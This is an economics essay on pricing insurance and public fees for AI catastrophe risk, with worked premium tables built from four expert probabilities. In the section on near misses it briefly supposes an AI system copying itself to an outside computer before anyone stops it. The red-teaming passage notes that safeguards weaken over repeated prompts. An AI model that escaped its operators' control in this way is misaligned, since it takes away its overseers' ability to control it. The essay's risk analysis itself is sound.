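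A Pigouvian fee has to cover all the harm, not just the claims. If an AI catastrophe killed a tenth of Americans, about 34 million people, and each death counted as $10 million, the harm would be $340 trillion. The four AI models surveyed in September 2026 gave a catastrophe on this scale a 0.01% chance within a year. At that probability, the expected harm is $34 billion, while the expected claim on a $100 billion indemnity is only $10 million. The fee would therefore depend mostly on disputed estimates of the very worst outcomes, which an insurer with a capped policy can ignore. Trout accepts that no government could pay out after an existential catastrophe, so the part of the fee charged for that risk is purely a tax.

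Adding an ambiguity load to a fee that already equals expected harm can lead developers to spend too much on safety. Suppose a system has a 1% yearly chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and a safety measure costing $60 million a year would halve that chance. The measure prevents $50 million of expected harm a year, so it is not worth buying. But if the agency multiplies the fee by 1.25, the measure lowers the developer's fee by $62.5 million a year, so the developer buys it anyway.

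A load based on the worst estimate can have the opposite effect. Suppose nine experts put the chance at 0.5% and a tenth puts it at 5%. After a new safeguard is introduced, the nine halve their estimates but the tenth doesn't change his. The average falls from 0.95% to 0.725%, which lowers the expected loss by $22.5 million a year. The worst-case fee stays at $500 million, so it gives the developer no reason to adopt the safeguard, even if the safeguard costs only $10 million.

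A load that shrinks when the developer supplies evidence is easier to justify. Suppose two experts put the probability of a loss at 0.5% and 1.5%, and the agency adds half the gap between the average and the higher estimate. The fee is $125 million, including a $25 million load. If the developer publishes test results that bring both experts to 1%, the load disappears, and the saving could pay for a good deal of outside testing.

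However, a developer whose tests would bring both experts' estimates to 1.4% would face a $140 million fee, so it would rather keep quiet. The agency could treat silence as bad news and charge silent developers more, or it could require the tests. Requiring them would get the evidence from every developer without adding a load to the premium.

Much of the disagreement about AI, such as when superintelligence will arrive, can't be settled by any one developer. A load for this disagreement would cost a careful developer as much as a careless one with the same average estimate. It would still discourage training runs, and Trout argues in the 2025 review of insurers' pricing that even crude premiums can usefully limit how much a company does. But a government that wants fewer training runs can tax them without presenting the tax as a price for risk.

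### Whether to err high or low

An agency that cannot know the right fee might prefer to err by charging too much. Charging too little encourages dangerous work at the public's expense, and an AI catastrophe may be impossible to reverse. The government would also find it hard to refuse help to the victims, even if it had not collected enough in fees.

Charging too much can delay useful technology or push developers to other countries. CSIS contrasts American insurers' retreat with guidelines that four Chinese ministries and agencies issued in March 2026 to expand insurance for AI and other priority technologies. Premiums for technology insurance in China reportedly grew about 44% in 2025, compared with 7.4% for the industry as a whole.

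If each dollar of undercharging does three times as much damage as each dollar of overcharging, the best fee is one with a 75% chance of being high enough. If the four experts who said 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely to be right, any fee based on a probability between 1% and 10% qualifies. The arithmetic mean of their estimates, 2.78%, is already in this range, so the agency would be erring high without adding a load. If undercharging did more than three times as much damage, the best fee would jump to one based on the 10% estimate. That would include a load, justified by the damage from undercharging rather than by a dislike of disagreement.

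### Proposals for frontier AI

Trout's 2025 proposal would require the few developers at the frontier to carry about $2 billion or more of private insurance against named catastrophes, from a highly rated insurer that they did not own individually. After talking to insurers, Trout expects that some would cover a few hundred million dollars for an annual premium of 6 to 10% of the limit, but that few would go much beyond $500 million. If the annual chance of a full claim were 1%, those premiums would be six to ten times the expected loss. Developers could refuse such a price if cover were voluntary, but a mandate would force them to pay whatever load the insurer chose.

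A mutual owned by the developers would soften this because it returns surpluses to its members, which makes a load partly a deposit. But the members might wait decades to learn whether they had paid too much. Trout's fallback is an association that all insurers would have to join, which would probably charge more than the mutual.

Trout and colleagues favour layers modelled on nuclear insurance, where private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the industry shares about the next $13 billion, and the government is the backstop. Nuclear operators pay for the middle layer after an accident, so nobody has to agree in advance how likely one is. This would be harder for AI, which has far fewer companies to share the bill. If five developers split a $13 billion layer, each would owe $2.6 billion, probably just after a disaster had lowered their share prices.

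CSIS supports a similar structure but wants Congress to prepare it in stages and collect incident data first, because a backstop without loss data would be "authorized in the dark". It also wants the law to define in advance which events count. After the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, the drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion, and its insurers fought the claim until 2024 over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied. Incident data would still help little in pricing the catastrophes that the government layer is meant to cover.

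Others doubt that existing schemes can cover AI without changes, or that the state should pay at all. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, told the US Treasury that the terrorism programme does not suit cyber risk and proposed a separate federal reinsurance scheme. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed compensation could leave the public bearing the losses while developers keep the profits. A fee equal to the expected loss, plus a charge for losses that coincide with an economic slump, would answer much of that objection.

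The government can also reduce the ambiguity. Trout and colleagues suggest that it share summary scores from classified tests of whether AI models could help with weapons or cyberattacks, which no private evaluator could produce.

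## A worked premium for a capped AI catastrophe layer

Suppose a policy covering a $10 billion layer of AI catastrophe risk pays the full amount if a defined catastrophe happens within the year, and nothing otherwise. Four equally credible experts put the chance of a claim at 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. The insurer must keep its yearly chance of ruin at or below 1 in 200, and capital costs it 10% a year.

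These inputs are illustrative, not forecasts. As in Dietz and Niehörster's hurricane examples, the policy stands alone, so the insurer has no other business to share the capital. The premium does not count towards that capital, and the prices exclude expenses and profit.

| Method | Expected loss | Capital held | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling, no capital | $278 million | None | $278 million |
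| The same, with a 25% multiplier | $278 million | None | $347 million |
| Linear pooling, frequency blending | $278 million | $10 billion | $1.28 billion |
| Linear pooling, severity blending | $278 million | $5 billion | $778 million |
| Geometric pooling throughout | $32 million | None | $32 million |
| Highest estimate, no capital | $1 billion | None | $1 billion |
| Highest estimate, with capital | $1 billion | $10 billion | $2 billion |

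The highest premium is about 60 times the lowest, although every row uses the same four experts. A government scheme that held no capital could start from the $278 million in the first row. A private insurer also has to decide how much capital to hold, and that decision can affect the premium more than the expected loss does.

Under frequency blending, the chance of losing $10 billion is the average of the experts' estimates, 2.78%. That is above the 0.5% limit, so the insurer must hold the full $10 billion, which costs $1 billion a year.

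At the 1-in-200 level, the loss is $10 billion under the forecasts of 10% and 1%, and zero under the other two. Severity blending averages these losses to $5 billion, but an insurer with $5 billion would fail if the catastrophe happened, and the customer would recover only a little over half the claim. On the average forecast, the insurer's chance of ruin would be 2.78%, more than five times the limit.

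Geometric pooling puts the chance of a claim at 0.32%, which is below the ruin threshold, so the constraint requires no capital. An insurer could sell $10 billion of cover for $32 million without holding any capital against it. Bradley points out that the threshold does not depend on how much is at stake. A sensible customer would therefore ask for proof that the insurer could pay. Holding the full $10 billion would raise the geometric price to $1.03 billion.

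Once the insurer holds full capital, the choice of probability affects the premium much less. The geometric, linear and highest estimates then give premiums of $1.03 billion, $1.28 billion and $2 billion. The largest premium is about twice the smallest, while the expected losses differ about 30-fold.

None of the $1.28 billion is an ambiguity load, because the policy would require the same capital and carry the same premium if everyone agreed that the risk was 2.78%. Disagreement about the risk cannot raise the capital above $10 billion, since the policy can never pay out more than that.

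### Why the attitude to ambiguity hardly matters

Under the α rule, which weights the highest and lowest chances of ruin, the insurer can avoid holding capital only if:

α × 10% + (1 − α) × 0.01% ≤ 0.5%

This holds when α is at most 0.049. Above that, an insurer must hold the full $10 billion, so a mostly optimistic insurer with an α of 0.1 charges the same $1.28 billion as a completely pessimistic one. The 10% estimate is 20 times the permitted chance of ruin, so even a small weight on it exceeds the limit.

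If the rule averages amounts of capital instead, each increase of 0.1 in α adds $1 billion of capital and $100 million to the premium. But at any α noticeably below 1, the insurer could not pay the claim in full, the same fault as in severity blending.

The experts' exact weights also matter less than one might expect. If the insurer gives the 10% expert a weight of only 1.4% and divides the rest equally among the others, the average is still just above 0.5%. The expected loss falls to $50 million, but the premium is still $1.05 billion.

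### Moving the threshold and removing an expert

The next table changes only the permitted chance of ruin.

| Permitted chance of ruin | Frequency blending | Severity blending | Geometric pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | $278 million | $528 million | $32 million |
| 1 in 50 | $1.28 billion | $528 million | $32 million |
| 1 in 200 | $1.28 billion | $778 million | $32 million |
| 1 in 500 | $1.28 billion | $778 million | $1.03 billion |
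| 1 in 2,000 | $1.28 billion | $1.03 billion | $1.03 billion |

The geometric premium jumps by $1 billion when the standard becomes stricter than about 1 in 308, and the frequency-blended premium jumps by the same amount at 1 in 36. Changing the standard has no other effect on either premium.

Removing one expert can have an equally large effect.

| Expert removed | Frequency blending | Severity blending | Geometric pooling | Highest estimate, with capital |
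|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.28 billion | $778 million | $32 million | $2 billion |
| 10% | $37 million | $370 million | $10 million | $1.1 billion |
| 1% | $1.34 billion | $670 million | $22 million | $2 billion |
| 0.1% | $1.37 billion | $1.03 billion | $48 million | $2 billion |
| 0.01% | $1.37 billion | $1.04 billion | $1.10 billion | $2 billion |

Without the 10% expert, the average falls to 0.37%, the capital requirement disappears, and the frequency-blended premium drops by 97%. Geometric pooling, which an insurer might adopt to limit the influence of extreme opinions, is more sensitive to the lowest estimate. Removing the 0.01% expert raises the pooled probability to 1.03% and the premium 34-fold.

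Xu and colleagues use a formula for AI agents that avoids these jumps. It adds a fraction of the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes, instead of a charge for capital set by a threshold. For this policy, that average is $5.6 billion under linear pooling, because a claim would occur in 2.78 of those five percentage points. With a fraction of 10%, chosen here to match the cost of capital, the premium is $833 million under linear pooling and $97 million under geometric pooling. The charge rises steadily with the probability, but it does not show that the insurer could pay the claim.

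### What the other assumptions are worth

If the insurer holds the full $10 billion in capital, each percentage point on the yearly cost of capital adds $100 million to the premium. At the 6% used for the dam policy, the frequency-blended premium would be $878 million. If the premium counted towards the $10 billion, the insurer would need less of its owners' money and could charge $1.16 billion.

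Dropping the stand-alone assumption could save far more. Suppose the insurer already holds $20 billion against a hurricane that has a 1% chance of costing that much. If the hurricane and the AI catastrophe are independent, the chance of both in one year is less than 0.03%. The $20 billion would pay for either disaster alone, so the AI policy would need no extra capital and would cost $278 million. Real insurers face losses of many sizes, and some of their other policies might also pay out in an AI catastrophe, so most would save less.

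The cost of capital also limits how much an insurer can reward safety. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports. A 40% discount on the $1.28 billion premium would be $511 million, almost twice the expected loss. If every expert halved their estimate because of a new safeguard, the premium would fall by only 11%, to $1.14 billion.

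Market prices provide a rough check on these premiums. Trout puts typical premiums at 0.05% to 0.5% of the policy limit for cyber insurance and 0.3% to 3% for technology companies' professional liability insurance. The geometric price, 0.32%, is within the cyber range. The frequency-blended price, 12.8%, is above the 6% to 10% that insurers suggested to Trout for AI catastrophe cover. A stand-alone insurer that paid 10% for capital covering the full limit could not charge less than 10%, even if a claim were almost impossible. The insurers Trout consulted were probably counting on cheaper capital or on sharing it with other policies.

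The policy is also 20 times the size at which Trout expects supply to fail. A catastrophe bond would fit the stand-alone assumption, since investors put up the whole payout in advance. But Trout and colleagues estimate that these bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover, so investors seem unlikely to supply $10 billion soon for a less familiar risk.

### Revising the price after clean years

If each expert's yearly probability p stays the same, Raiffa's formula for updating the weights gives, after n clean years:

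new weight ∝ old weight × (1 − p)ⁿ

The insurer then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

| Clean years | Weight on the 10% expert | Average probability | Frequency blending | Severity blending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 2.78% | $1.28 billion | $778 million |
| 5 | 17% | 1.97% | $1.20 billion | $633 million |
| 10 | 11% | 1.39% | $1.14 billion | $525 million |
| 20 | 4% | 0.73% | $1.07 billion | $395 million |
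| 28 | 2% | 0.50% | $50 million | $341 million |

Twenty years without a loss cut the expected loss by 74% but the frequency-blended premium by only 16%, because the insurer still holds $10 billion in capital. In the 28th year, the average annual probability of a loss falls below the 0.5% threshold, and the premium drops from $1.05 billion to $50 million. The insurer learns very little about AI that year, so this 95% cut reflects the threshold more than new information about the risk.

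A catastrophe after ten clean years would undo the reductions at once, raising the average from 1.4% to 8.0%, because it would be strong evidence for the expert who estimated 10%. Fackler designed his method for loss-free records to react more gently. In his reinsurance example, a first loss after ten clean years raises the estimated frequency from 8.9% to 12.1%, and the premium by 36%. His method suits an insurer and a customer who want stable renewals, but it is less suitable when the main question is which of several very different forecasts is right.

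An insurer could also keep the price high and return money later. The first American nuclear insurers faced even wider disagreement than there is among the four experts here. In *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard* (1959), Butler reports that some experts put the yearly chance of a serious loss at a large reactor anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Others thought the question too vague for numbers. Two insurance pools nevertheless offered $60 million of cover per site.

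Even on the highest of those estimates, the expected loss from a serious accident was at most $600 a year per reactor. The larger pool expected to collect more than $500,000 in 1959, enough to cover its share of that loss on over a thousand reactors. Premiums also had to cover smaller accidents and heavy start-up costs, but the experts' estimates can explain little of the price. The pool had paid no claims by then, and it later began returning part of its premiums, according to the timeline on the *About Us* page of its successor, American Nuclear Insurers.

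Refunds are also risky, because even if the 10% expert is right, there is a 59% chance of five years without a catastrophe. An insurer that refunded most of its premiums after five such years could easily give away money it would need in the sixth.

### When the danger changes every year

The table of clean years applies only if next year's AI systems are as dangerous as last year's. Suppose the experts agree that the danger doubles every year. After one clean year, the weights shift slightly towards the optimists, but the four estimates double to 20%, 2%, 0.2% and 0.02%. The average rises from 2.78% to 5.2%, so a premium based on the old estimates would be much too low.

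Past clean years are also weaker evidence of low risk if the danger has been growing. If the experts give the original four figures for the coming year but think the danger has doubled each year until now, the 10% expert would have said 5% for last year and 2.5% for the year before. Five clean years would then lower the average only to 2.61%, compared with 1.97% under constant risk.

Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold during a one-year policy. The risk may not grow as fast, since safeguards improve too, but an insurer cannot assume it stays constant. Claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices, and by then customers may have stopped using the systems it describes.

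### Evidence that arrives sooner

An insurer could learn which experts to trust much faster from near misses than from catastrophes. Suppose it asks the four experts how likely it is that an AI system will copy itself to an outside computer within the year before anyone stops it. From the most to the least worried, they answer 60%, 20%, 5% and 2%. Updating the experts' weights raises the average probability of a catastrophe to 7.1% if the event happens and lowers it to 1.6% if it doesn't. One year without the event would be about as informative as eight years without a catastrophe, assuming the risk stays constant.

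This works only if the insurer defines the near miss in advance and would hear about it. Trout and colleagues warn that companies may bury investigation findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. They propose mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymous database like the one NASA runs for aviation. If developers can hide near misses, a year without reports deserves much less weight. The experts' answers must also reflect a real link between the near miss and the catastrophe. An expert who is good at predicting escapes might still be wrong about how often one would cause $10 billion of damage.

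Ordinary incident counts are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Trout and colleagues combined several measures and found that AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the period. But an insurer covering a whole year of a developer's activity cares about the total, which was still rising. The worst cases also became more serious, going from a chatbot that invented an airline refund policy to lawsuits over deaths. Trout and colleagues caution that their data are noisy and cover a short period.

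Tests of the current system avoid the delay. Performance evaluations measure how often it fails under expected conditions, and Trout and colleagues suggest using the results as rough probabilities until insurers have enough claims. In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make the system fail, which shows how bad a failure could be. For an all-or-nothing policy, red teaming matters mainly if it shows whether a failure could be large enough to trigger the payout. Safeguards that hold on the first prompt often weaken by the tenth, so a short test may be falsely reassuring. Before testing, the insurer should ask each expert how likely a dangerous system would be to pass, and it should repeat the tests when the system changes.

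Xu and colleagues use the logs of AI agents' actions to estimate losses before there are any claims. Experts reviewing 300 of their loss estimates accepted 295 unchanged. But their mathematical argument for learning prices from logs applies to agents with a defined role and limited permissions. A general-purpose system can act in too many ways for past logs to cover them all, so the method is a poor guide to the most serious AI catastrophes.

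### The premium setter's record

The insurer should publish enough for another analyst to reproduce the price. For the frequency-blended premium, the record could look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cover | $10 billion in full after a defined AI catastrophe within one year |
| Estimates | 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, each with its date, evidence and any conversion |
| Experts approached | All of them, including any who would not give a figure |
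| Weights | 25% each, because no record separates the experts |
| Pooling rule | Linear, because the premium must cover the expected loss |
| Survival constraint | At most a 1-in-200 chance of ruin, using frequency blending |
| Capital | $10 billion at 10% a year, with no other policies and no credit for the premium |
| Premium | $278 million for expected loss and $1 billion for capital |
| Ambiguity load | None |
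| Sensitivity | $37 million without the 10% expert, $278 million if other business already provides the capital |
| Revision | Named tests and near misses, with each expert's forecast of the results |

Bradley treats the permitted chance of ruin and the confidence required in it as separate choices. Here, the required confidence determines which experts' estimates the insurer must allow for. If it allows for only the two lowest, it needs no capital. If it also allows for the 1% estimate, it needs $10 billion. An insurer that follows Bradley's approach should record both the permitted chance of ruin and the required confidence, because it could claim to meet a 1-in-200 standard in either case.

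The insurer may have to keep some details private, such as experts' names or security flaws that testers found, but it can still publish the numbers and explain why it withheld the rest. It should settle the pooling rule, the weights and the revision rule before anyone calculates a premium.

### Signs that the calculation has gone wrong

Several mistakes are visible in the numbers:

- The insurer holds some capital for a stand-alone, all-or-nothing policy, but less than the full payout. It is paying for capital that would not save it.
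- The premium is below the price of an agreed risk with the same average probability. Severity blending does this here by $500 million.
- The expected loss and the capital come from different pools. Adding the geometric expected loss of $32 million to the capital cost from frequency blending gives a plausible $1.03 billion, but the insurer has used 0.32% for one part and 2.78% for the other.
- A multiplier for disagreement applies to the whole premium. Adding 25% to $1.28 billion raises it by $319 million, and $250 million of that is a surcharge on the cost of capital, which nobody disputes.
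- The premium is above $2 billion before expenses and profit. Even the most pessimistic expert's estimate, with full capital, does not support that price.
- A tiny change in the threshold or the evidence moves the premium by $1 billion. The arithmetic may be correct, but the insurer should show the prices on both sides of the jump and explain why it chose one.
- The price falls automatically after a clean year in which the developer released a much more capable system.
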